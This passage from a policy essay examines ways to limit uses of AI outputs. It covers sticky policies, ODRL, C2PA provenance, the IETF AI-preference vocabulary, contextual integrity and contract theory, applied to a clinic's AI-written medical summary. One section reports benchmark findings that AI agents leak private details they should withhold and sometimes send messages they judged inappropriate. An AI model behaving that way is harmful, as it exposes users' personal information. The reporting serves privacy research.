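Sticky policies, which IBM researchers proposed in 2002, are harder to ignore. They keep a person's conditions attached to her data wherever the data go. Researchers at Hewlett-Packard added encryption. The sender encrypts the data together with the policy, and a recipient who wants to read them must ask a trusted third party for the key. The third party can check who the recipient is, record the recipient's promise to follow the policy, and withhold the key. This gives the sender control over first access and evidence of who accepted which conditions. However, once the recipient has decrypted the data, the encryption can't stop the recipient from using them for another purpose.

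The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a W3C standard since 2018, provides a common format for such conditions. A policy consists of permissions, prohibitions and duties. Each permission names an asset and an action, and can add constraints. The voice actor who allowed two radio advertisements for product P in 2027 could express her permission as follows:

| Part of the policy | Value | What software can check |
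|---|---|---|
| Asset | The clone of her voice | Whether this is the right file |
| Action | Play | The action, if the producer's own system performs it |
| Constraint on number | No more than two | Uses within that system |
| Constraint on date | Before 1 January 2028 | The date |
| Constraint on purpose | Advertising product P | Only the purpose that the producer enters |
| Duty | Pay a fee | Payment, if the system is linked to the accounts |

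The purpose is the hardest part to verify, although it matters most to her. A producer that enters "product P" and then advertises a casino passes the check. But to pass, the producer has to make a specific false statement, which she could use against the producer in court.

Provenance metadata describe where content came from. The main standard is from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders in 2021 included Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Software that supports it attaches a signed record of which tool created a file and any edits to it. The record also contains a code calculated from the content, so that other software can detect later changes. A valid signature proves who signed the record, but the record may still be false.

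If the designer's picture of a crowded hospital had carried such a record, the magazine could have seen that an AI system generated it. The record would not have prevented the magazine from printing the picture beside a false story, but it would have made it harder to claim the picture was a photograph. Article 50 of the AI Act has a similar limitation. It requires providers to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable way, but the mark shows only that the content is artificial, not what anyone may do with it.

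Any label can be lost when people copy or convert a file, and recipients can ignore it. A missing label therefore does not show that a person made the content or that its use is unrestricted.

### The IETF's categories of AI use

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing a label for the opposite direction, from publishers to AI companies. In January 2025 it set up a working group to let publishers state how AI systems may use their content, according to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025). The latest draft, from September 2026, is *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026). It has three categories:

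| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| AI Training | Using content to change the learned parameters of a generative model |
| AI Use | Giving content to a generative model as input, unless the user supplied it directly |
| Search | Selecting content and directing users to it, with a link and without generated summaries |

A publisher can allow or disallow each category. If it does neither, its preference is "unknown", and the draft doesn't specify what an AI company should do. If two statements about the same content conflict, the more restrictive one applies.

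The group has argued for more than a year about whether to define categories by how a system processes content or by what it shows people. An earlier draft separated training a model from using content as input to a trained one. At a meeting in Zürich in October 2025, participants from companies that run search engines and develop AI objected to this, according to Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2026). They argued that traditional search and AI summaries can process content in similar ways, but that a list of links sends readers to the publisher while a summary may replace the visit. The group therefore drafted an "AI output" category, with search as a narrower case that required a link and verbatim excerpts.

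A search company explained that ordinary search now depends on training models with the content it indexes. Publishers that allowed search but prohibited training might therefore disappear from the results. The group responded by letting each output category include whatever training it needed. IETF minutes show that by March 2026 participants had criticised "AI output" as well, and the chair suggested categories based on purpose.

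The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that some participants feared a "bait-and-switch", in which a developer trains a model for a purpose outside the training category and later uses it to generate content. Most people in the room preferred a broad definition covering all AI models. The September draft is narrower again and excludes training for exclusively non-generative tasks, even if the model could generate content. A developer could therefore train a spam filter on a publisher's articles despite the publisher's objection. If someone later used that filter to write articles, the category would apply, but the training would already have happened.

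Another participant objected to trying to control use after publication at all. She thought it conflicted with the basic bargain of the open web, in which people who publish something have traditionally accepted that readers will learn from it and use what they learn. Publishers answered that AI systems increasingly replace the site visits that used to fund their work, and can attribute invented recipes or travel plans to them.

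The September draft keeps part of the output-based approach in its Search category. A publisher that allows search also allows a search company to train models on its content, but only if the company uses those models and their outputs exclusively for search. The draft can tie permission to use in this way because a search page has recognisable features. Defining the category by its outputs makes visible uses easier to check, since anyone can see whether a result contains a link or a generated summary. Publishers must still trust the company to use the model exclusively for search, because outsiders cannot easily check whether it also answers questions in the company's chatbot.

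The draft also contains an unresolved proposal to require developers who distribute a model to pass on the preferences of the publishers whose content it was trained on. This would be closer than the other labels to the purpose limitation for models that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want, but a model trained on millions of websites would come with millions of preferences or a rough summary of them.

The group missed its original deadline of August 2025 and a revised one a year later, and the September draft states that it does not reflect consensus. It also states that "Preferences are not a security mechanism", so any duty to obey them has to come from outside the draft. In the EU, the 2019 copyright directive lets rights holders reserve their work from commercial text and data mining by machine-readable means, so a preference against training may have legal force there.

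### Judging flows by their context

A list of purposes is useful only if somebody can write it in advance. The information scientist Helen Nissenbaum proposed a different approach in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). She argued that people object to flows of information that break the norms of the setting in which they shared it, rather than to sharing itself. Five elements describe any flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the condition under which it passes, such as confidentiality or consent.

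*Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may expect to go to a physician but not to a bank's loan officer. The sender, subject and type of information can be the same in both cases. A filter that looks only for medical terms would block both messages or pass both, whereas contextual integrity distinguishes them by recipient and by the conditions on sharing.

This resembles a permission based on the context of use, but contextual integrity deals with whether information about somebody should reach a recipient more than with what the recipient later does with it. It is also little help with outputs that are not about anyone, such as the fraudster's investment brochure. Applying it also requires somebody to know the norms. Most people would agree about the loan officer, but they might disagree about whether an assistant should tell a manager that an employee missed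 a meeting because of a migraine.

#### Tests of models and agents

*CIMemories* (2025), by Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues, tested whether AI models respect such norms. The researchers gave models invented user profiles, each with more than 100 personal details, and asked them to write messages for various tasks. Each detail was necessary for some tasks and inappropriate for others. The worst model disclosed up to 69% of the details it should have withheld. OpenAI's GPT-5, since superseded, had a violation rate of 0.1% on a single task, but this rose to 9.6% over 40 tasks, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran each request five times.

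Leaks also accumulate with repetition in newer tests of agents. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), repeating each task five times raised the leak rate by 4 to 19 percentage points. A person who uses an assistant every day will make far more than five requests, so a low leak rate on a single attempt is poor evidence that the assistant will keep information private. Agents protected credit card numbers and other explicit identifiers far better than contextual information such as personal preferences, probably because a card number looks sensitive in any context, while whether a preference is sensitive depends on who sees it.

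The tests have also become more realistic. *Capable but Careless* (2026) examines agents that operate several applications on a screen and must share some information to finish the job while withholding the rest. *Loose Lips* extends *CIMemories* to conversations between agents, to see how the instructions, the model and the length of the conversation affect leaks. Another line of work, which *MPCI-Bench* (2026) summarises, compares models' judgments with their actions, because a model may correctly answer that a flow is inappropriate and then send the message anyway.

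A separate check before the agent acts can greatly reduce privacy leaks. *Privacy in Action* (2025) tested a step in which the system first lists the information flows in a task and judges each one. Leaks fell from 36.1% to 7.3% with DeepSeek-R1 and from 33.1% to 8.3% with GPT-4o. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) also considers what a recipient could infer from a message. It reduced failures at individual steps by 53% to 80%, but it also made the agents less useful, by an amount that varied by model.

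In most of these tests, researchers decided which flows were appropriate, often in invented situations. A high score shows that a system can apply norms its testers regard as clear. It is weaker evidence of how the system handles disputed cases, where people are most likely to want to set their own permissions.

### Enforcement at generation, on platforms and after copying

A provider that runs its own model can enforce limits before producing an output, because it can see the request and the account and refuse to answer. It can also keep a log. If the letting agency asks a chatbot to rank applicants by how likely they are to complain, the request reveals the use. A request to summarise an applicant's posts doesn't, because the same summary could help a journalist, a friend or the applicant herself. The provider could ask the agency to state its purpose, but it would then depend on an honest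 answer, as Byun and colleagues' database did. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up these checks.

Software can check somewhat more of how an output is used when the AI is an agent. A chatbot only gives the user a text, but an agent may also send the email, update the file or reject the application, which lets software check the recipient and the consequence. An agent that has summarised an applicant's posts could refuse to enter a rejection based on them, although the agency could still copy the summary and reject the applicant itself.

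An online platform can check AI outputs later, when people upload them. It can read a provenance record, compare an uploaded voice with that of a person who has complained, and remove or label the content. It also has some of the context that the model's provider missed, such as the false story printed beside the hospital picture. However, it cannot check outputs that people use privately, and many harmful decisions about tenants, employees and borrowers happen in private.

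Once someone copies an output into another system, the limit depends mainly on that system's owner. An employer that wants to comply can label the text when it arrives. A purchasing department that stores a chatbot's answer about a supplier's director could mark it "supplier checks", and the database would then block a recruiter from retrieving it under "hiring". For personal data, this would help the employer show that it respected purpose limitation. The European Health Data Space goes further by requiring researchers to work in a secure processing environment, where somebody can inspect their work.

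An owner who does not want to comply will not install such a system. A regulator or court then has to infer the purpose from what the person did with the text, much as the hospital auditor does with the X-rays, but usually without a log.

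## Writing a permission for uses that cannot be listed

A clinic uses AI software that listens to consultations and writes a summary of each one for the patient's file. One summary reads: "Panic attacks and poor sleep since separating from her husband in March. Drinks wine most evenings. Sought help early and is coping well with her daughter. Refer to cardiologist to rule out a heart problem." The clinic has to decide who may use the summary and for what purposes.

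The summary contains health data about an identifiable woman, so purpose limitation is a legal duty for the clinic and for any company that receives a copy. If a permission is stricter than the law, its extra terms bind only those who accept them. The GDPR does not cover an output without personal data, such as a leaflet on panic attacks, so for that output it serves only as an analogy.

### One summary, five uses

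The clinic might begin with the one-line permission "For the patient's care only." This works for the cardiologist, who needs the summary to treat the patient.

It does not work for the patient herself. In the CJEU's *Case C-307/22* (2023), a patient wanted a copy of his medical records to find out whether he could sue over his treatment, and German law made him pay for it. The Court held that a doctor must provide the first copy free and cannot demand a reason. The exception for abuse is narrow. Mondaq explains that after the *Brillen Rottler* judgment, a controller can refuse even a first request if it proves that the person intended to abuse EU law to obtain compensation. Otherwise the patient can have her summary and show it to her sister, a lawyer or a newspaper.

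Her health insurer may need the summary to pay for the cardiologist, but it would also like to use it to set next year's premium. Setting a premium is not care, so the insurer would need her explicit consent or another exception for health data. But it could ask her for her free copy and refuse to insure her without it. The clinic is not involved in that request, so the clinic's permission cannot prevent it, and only a law that applies to insurers can.

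Her husband wants the summary as evidence in a dispute over custody of their daughter. As with the Swedish staff register, national law may let a court order the clinic to produce it even though it was created for another purpose. Under the CJEU's *Norra Stockholm Bygg AB v Per Nycander AB* (2023), the judge must first weigh the interests of the people concerned and consider less intrusive evidence, such as testimony from selected witnesses. The judge can also forbid the parties to use the document outside the proceedings. National law may protect the clinic from having to produce the summary, as the Swedish rules in that case generally exempt doctors from producing documents about what people told them in confidence.

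However, the husband may already have a copy, perhaps from a shared computer. In *NTH Haustechnik*, an employer used a former employee's ID and password to get into her private eBay account. According to ACA-Europe, the CJEU held that EU law does not prevent a national court from using evidence that one side obtained unlawfully. Before disclosing the data, the court must check that it discloses no more than necessary. Lexxion's *Data Protection Insider, Issue 156* adds that a court may use data that a party collected without giving the notice the GDPR requires. A permission that says "For the patient's care only" would therefore not keep the summary out of court.

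Finally, the software company wants to train its next model on the summary. The clinic could argue that better summaries improve care, but the company might also use the model for other products. Some countries leave less room for this argument. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that India's data protection act has a closed list of uses that need no consent, and no general clause for balancing interests. A company that wants to train on existing customer data must get fresh consent if the original consent did not cover training, anonymise the data, or give up the training. But one item on the list covers data that people volunteer for a specified purpose, and the Indian regulator will have to decide whether that includes closely related purposes.

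The patient's consent may not be enough for training either. If the clinic wanted to train its own model on the summaries, it would also have to check the terms of the company whose model generated them. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that six developers prohibited training other models on their outputs and another 16 prohibited building a competing service.

### Why a longer list does not help

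If the clinic tried to list more uses, it might distinguish 12 kinds of recipient (such as relatives, pharmacists, employers and courts), 10 functions (such as treating, pricing, hiring and training) and 4 levels of consequence. That gives 12 × 10 × 4 = 480 contexts of use, and a patient who spent 30 seconds on each would need four hours. Many of the combinations make no sense, such as a pharmacist deciding custody, but someone would still have to read them to rule them out. Another kind of recipient would add 40 contexts, and another function would add 48.

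The list would also become outdated. If a company in 2035 sold software that estimated people's risk of dementia from changes in their old medical summaries, a patient in 2026 could not have allowed or refused that use by name.

Even an up-to-date list of uses could not distinguish between the two sides' uses of the document in the custody dispute. The patient's lawyer would quote "coping well with her daughter", and her husband's lawyer would quote "drinks wine most evenings". Both would be quoting the same document to the same judge for the same decision. A clause allowing use in "custody proceedings" would therefore allow both arguments, while forbidding that use would block evidence that might have helped the patient.

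### Unforeseen, too many to list, or unobservable

When people object that nobody can list the uses of an AI output, they may mean any of three problems:

| Problem | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can foresee the use | The dementia software of 2035 | Settling in advance who will decide |
| There are too many uses to list | Interpreters, school nurses, physiotherapists and hundreds of others | A category or a general standard |
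| Nobody can observe the use | An insurer reads the summary, raises the price and says the reason was her age | Fewer copies, access logs, a duty to explain decisions |

Economists explain gaps in business contracts in much the same way. Tirole's *Incomplete Contracts* (1999) lists three usual explanations: the parties cannot foresee every event, describing them all would cost too much, or a court could not verify what happened.

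A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another. The insurer's use is easy to foresee and one line can forbid it, but better drafting won't help if nobody can see what the insurer did. Seeing a use doesn't help either if nobody acts on it. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) describes a "flood" of datasets and models built from OpenAI's outputs despite its ban on using them to build competing models, some with names that openly refer to GPT, such as "GPT4All".

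### Who decides what the permission leaves out

Oliver Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), gives the example of a power plant next to a coal mine. The two companies sign a contract that fixes the quantity, quality and price of the coal for many years. Ten years later the plant needs low-ash coal, which is more expensive to produce, but the contract does not mention ash. The mine's owner can supply high-ash coal or charge a great deal for the better kind. Sanford Grossman and Hart used the term "residual control right" for the right to decide matters that a contract does not cover. In their 1986 theory, which Hart developed further with John Moore, owning an asset means having this right over it.

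A mine has one owner, but in practice anyone with a copy of the summary can decide how to use it. The default for unlisted uses is meant to determine who makes that decision. Forbidding those uses without the patient's agreement leaves the decision to her, while allowing them leaves it to whoever holds a copy. A health-data permit gives the decision to a public authority.

Hart's work on prisons, with Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, shows the danger of letting the holder decide on unlisted uses. Governments' contracts with private prisons covered food, hygiene and education in some detail, but left gaps about guard quality. A contractor could save money by hiring unqualified guards, while the government and society bore the harm from the resulting violence. A software company is in a similar position if it profits from unlisted uses of summaries while patients suffer the harm.

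But the patient should not make every decision. In Hart's theory, a power plant that buys the mine can insist on low-ash coal, but the mine's manager then needs permission to try her own ideas and has less reason to develop any. A software company that must ask 100,000 patients before it can study a recurring error in their summaries will also have less reason to look for errors. And neither the patient nor the company can be relied on to represent the daughter, whose interests matter most in the custody dispute.

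Being unable to describe future uses may also matter less than it seems. Maskin and Tirole argue in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that people can still write a good contract if they can estimate the probabilities of their future gains and losses. The patient cannot describe the dementia software, but she knows that she does not want to pay more for insurance or lose her job or her daughter. This is a good argument for limits based on consequences.

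Maskin and Tirole's argument is less convincing as an account of what people actually do. The contracts it relies on can be elaborate. In Hart's example, the mine's manager states her costs, the power plant can challenge her figure, and a test backed by large fines discourages both from lying. Hart knows of no real contract that works this way and concludes that people are not fully rational. In *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, Tirole (2008) points out that thinking about future events takes time and effort, so people rely on rules of thumb and leave gaps in their contracts. A patient filling in a consent form in a waiting room will probably do the same.

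### When to decide

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a judge or regulator works out what a standard requires afterwards. For example, "No insurer may use this summary to set a price" is a rule, and "Nobody may use this summary unfairly" is a standard.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that legal rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more for people to interpret and for courts to apply. It adds that people are more likely to comply when they can cheaply find out what the law requires. This suggests writing rules for common uses of AI outputs and leaving rare ones to a standard.

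Suppose a rule takes 100 units of work to write and 0.1 to apply to each use, while a standard takes 5 to write and 2 to apply. After 50 uses, the rule takes less work in total. Clinics send summaries to specialists every day, so a rule for that would soon save work, but a rule about dementia software might never apply to anything.

Kaplow treats the level of detail as a separate question. "No insurers" is a simple rule, but it would stop the insurer from paying for the cardiologist, and it would not stop an employer from using the summary to decide whom to dismiss. A more detailed rule could fix both problems, but each exception makes it longer and harder to apply.

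### Six forms of permission

The clinic can choose one of six forms of permission or combine them. The table covers only the clinic's terms, which a court can override. It leaves out the patient's own copy, which she is legally entitled to under every form.

| Form and sample clause | Cardiologist | Insurer's price | Custody dispute | Training a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted list: "Treatment and billing only" | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
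| Prohibited list: "No insurance pricing or advertising" | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Compatibility standard: "Uses closely linked to her care that she would expect" | Allowed | Forbidden | Probably forbidden | Disputed |
| Role or sector: "Health professionals only" | Allowed | Forbidden, unless the insurer's own doctor reads it | Allowed for a court-appointed psychologist, forbidden for lawyers | Allowed for a hospital doctor, forbidden for a software company |
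| Consequence: "No use that costs her money, work or contact with her child" | Allowed | Allowed only if the price does not rise | Allowed only if it does not count against her | Allowed, unless the model is later used against her |
| Asking again: "Ask her before each use" | Allowed after a delay | Her choice, perhaps under pressure | Her choice | Her choice, if she replies |

A list of permitted uses protects her well against uses nobody foresaw because it forbids them, but it also forbids harmless ones, such as letting an interpreter translate the summary for her mother. A list of prohibited uses, like the AI Act's bans, would allow any new use until somebody added it.

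The compatibility standard, which the GDPR uses in Article 6(4), can permit or rule out new uses, but people will disagree about cases such as training. It works better if the parties have some reason to interpret it honestly. Frydlinger and Hart (2024), in *Overcoming Contractual Incompleteness*, suggest writing widely accepted norms, such as fairness and integrity, into contracts as guiding principles. They believe most people are inclined to follow such norms, and more so when a formal contract includes them. This may well work between the clinic and a cardiologist it deals with every week, but it is less likely to influence an insurer that got the summary from someone else.

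A limit by role is the easiest to check, since a clinic can verify that someone is a doctor. But a doctor can work for an insurer, and her role does not determine how she uses the summary. Some AI providers impose similar limits by restricting how customers in law, finance and medicine can use their models.

A limit by consequence comes closest to what worries the patient, and it can cover tools not yet invented. However, the clause in the table protects only her. In the custody dispute, it would let her use the favourable sentences and stop her husband from using the unfavourable ones, even if her drinking put their daughter at risk. A limit by consequence has to specify whose losses count, and a judge in a custody case should put the child's losses first.

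Asking again suits rare and important uses, as dynamic consent does in medical research. For referrals it would only slow down her treatment.

### What each default costs

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates when asking is worthwhile. Suppose an unlisted use has a chance *q* of causing harm *L*, and otherwise brings a benefit *B*. Asking imposes a burden *c* and always leads to the right decision.

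- Forbidding the use loses the benefit whenever it would have been harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − *q*)*B*.
- Allowing it has an expected cost of *qL*.
- Asking costs *c*.

With *q* = 0.1, *L* = 50, *B* = 4 and *c* = 1, forbidding costs 3.6, allowing costs 5 and asking costs 1. Asking is clearly best, but the result changes with the chance of harm:

| Chance of harm | Forbid | Allow | Ask |
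|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001, perhaps a referral to a specialist | 4.0 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.1, the original example | 3.6 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.9, perhaps insurance pricing | 0.4 | 45 | 1 |

With these numbers, it is best to ask if the chance of harm is between 2% and 75%, to allow the use without asking if the chance is lower, and to forbid the use if it is higher.

The calculation so far holds only if everybody replies. If only 30% do, and silence means no, the other 70% lose the benefit of a harmless use. The expected loss from asking is then 1 + 0.7 × 3.6 = 3.52, barely below the 3.6 from forbidding. Treating silence as agreement would raise it to 1 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.5. If silence means no and fewer than about 28% reply, forbidding has the lower expected loss. A clinic that wants to rely on asking should therefore first find out what share of its patients answer messages.

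The model adds the company's benefit to the patient's harm as if one person received both. It treats each request separately, although people who receive many requests stop reading them and reply less often. It also assumes that consent is free and well informed, which is doubtful if an insurer is asking, and that people who are supposed to ask for it do. Its most serious weakness is with unforeseen uses, because nobody can estimate *q* for software that does not exist. If the harm could be severe and permanent, that uncertainty is a reason to forbid the use or to ask first, even if the best guess favours allowing it.

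### A second draft

The clinic can do better than "For the patient's care only" by combining several forms:

1. Health professionals may use this summary to treat the patient, and the clinic and her insurer may use it to settle the bill.
2. The patient may have a copy and use it as she likes.
3. Nobody may use it to refuse her insurance, credit, housing or work, or to offer her worse terms, even if she agrees.
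4. If a court orders the clinic to produce it, the clinic will disclose only what the order requires and ask the court to forbid other uses.
5. Anyone who wants to use it for something else, or to anonymise it for something else, must ask her first. No reply means no.
6. The clinic will keep a record of every recipient, and recipients other than the patient and the courts must accept these terms.

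The cardiologist can use the summary at once under clause 1, and the patient gets her copy under clause 2. The insurer can pay the bill, but clause 3 bars it from using the summary to raise her premium, even if she agrees. Otherwise, an insurer could make agreement a condition of cover. Clause 3 still allows the insurer to offer her a lower premium, but insurers could then treat customers who don't share their summaries as bad risks. A legislator might therefore prefer to ban the use of summaries in pricing altogether.

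In the custody dispute, clause 4 binds only the clinic. It does not cover a copy that the husband found at home, and the judge decides what to do with that. Clause 5 requires her consent for training, even if the software company anonymises the summary first. If only 30% of patients reply, the company will have far less data, and the patients who reply may not be typical.

The dementia software is the hardest test. An employer who used it to choose whom to dismiss would break clause 3, provided the employer had accepted the terms. A researcher would have to ask under clause 5. But the patient's own doctor could claim that clause 1 allows its use, since assessing her risk of dementia is arguably part of treating her, even though she might strongly prefer not to know. In 2035 somebody would have to interpret "to treat the patient" as a standard, although it looks like a precise rule today.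 The clinic should ask her before relying on it.

The draft also depends on other people's cooperation. Much of it repeats duties the clinic already has under the GDPR. Clause 3 goes further, but an insurer that received the summary from the patient has never agreed to that clause. Clause 6 lets the clinic trace the copies it sent, but not what the recipients did with them.

### Is purpose the wrong thing to regulate?

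There is a good case against regulating general-purpose tools by purpose. *AI Model Registries* (2024), a proposal for public registers of AI models, acknowledges that intended uses are complex to define and offers the simple description "This model generates strings of text based on prompts", which fits every language model. The proposal still considers such a description useful for a register, but it would not help anybody decide whether an insurer may read a medical summary.

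Purposes are also easy to misstate. An insurer that wants to raise a price can claim that its purpose is fraud prevention, and a patient who pays more suffers the same loss either way. Rules about purpose mostly burden honest people, who stop to ask whether a helpful new use is allowed. Societies punish fraud, discrimination and negligence whatever tools people used, without licensing paper or electricity for listed purposes. On this view, lawmakers should prohibit harmful results and not restrict how outputs are used.

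However, most limits on consequences are also limits on purpose. "Nobody may use this summary to raise her premium" describes a consequence, but it also rules out a purpose for the summary. To enforce it, a regulator has to establish what the insurer used the summary for, just as it would under purpose limitation. But here the legislator has picked out a few purposes that cause serious harm and restricted the person who acts on the output, rather than asking a developer or a clinic to predict every use.

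A law could also protect the patient without mentioning the summary, for example by requiring insurers to charge everyone of the same age the same price. This rule would be easier to enforce because nobody would have to investigate what the insurer had read. Legislators should regulate the result this directly where they are willing to, but they are unlikely to do so for every decision that a medical summary might influence.

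A limit based only on results would also miss some wrongs. If a receptionist at the clinic reads the summary out of curiosity and tells nobody, the patient doesn't pay more for insurance, lose her job, or lose her daughter. Most patients would still object, because the receptionist had no reason connected with their care to read it.
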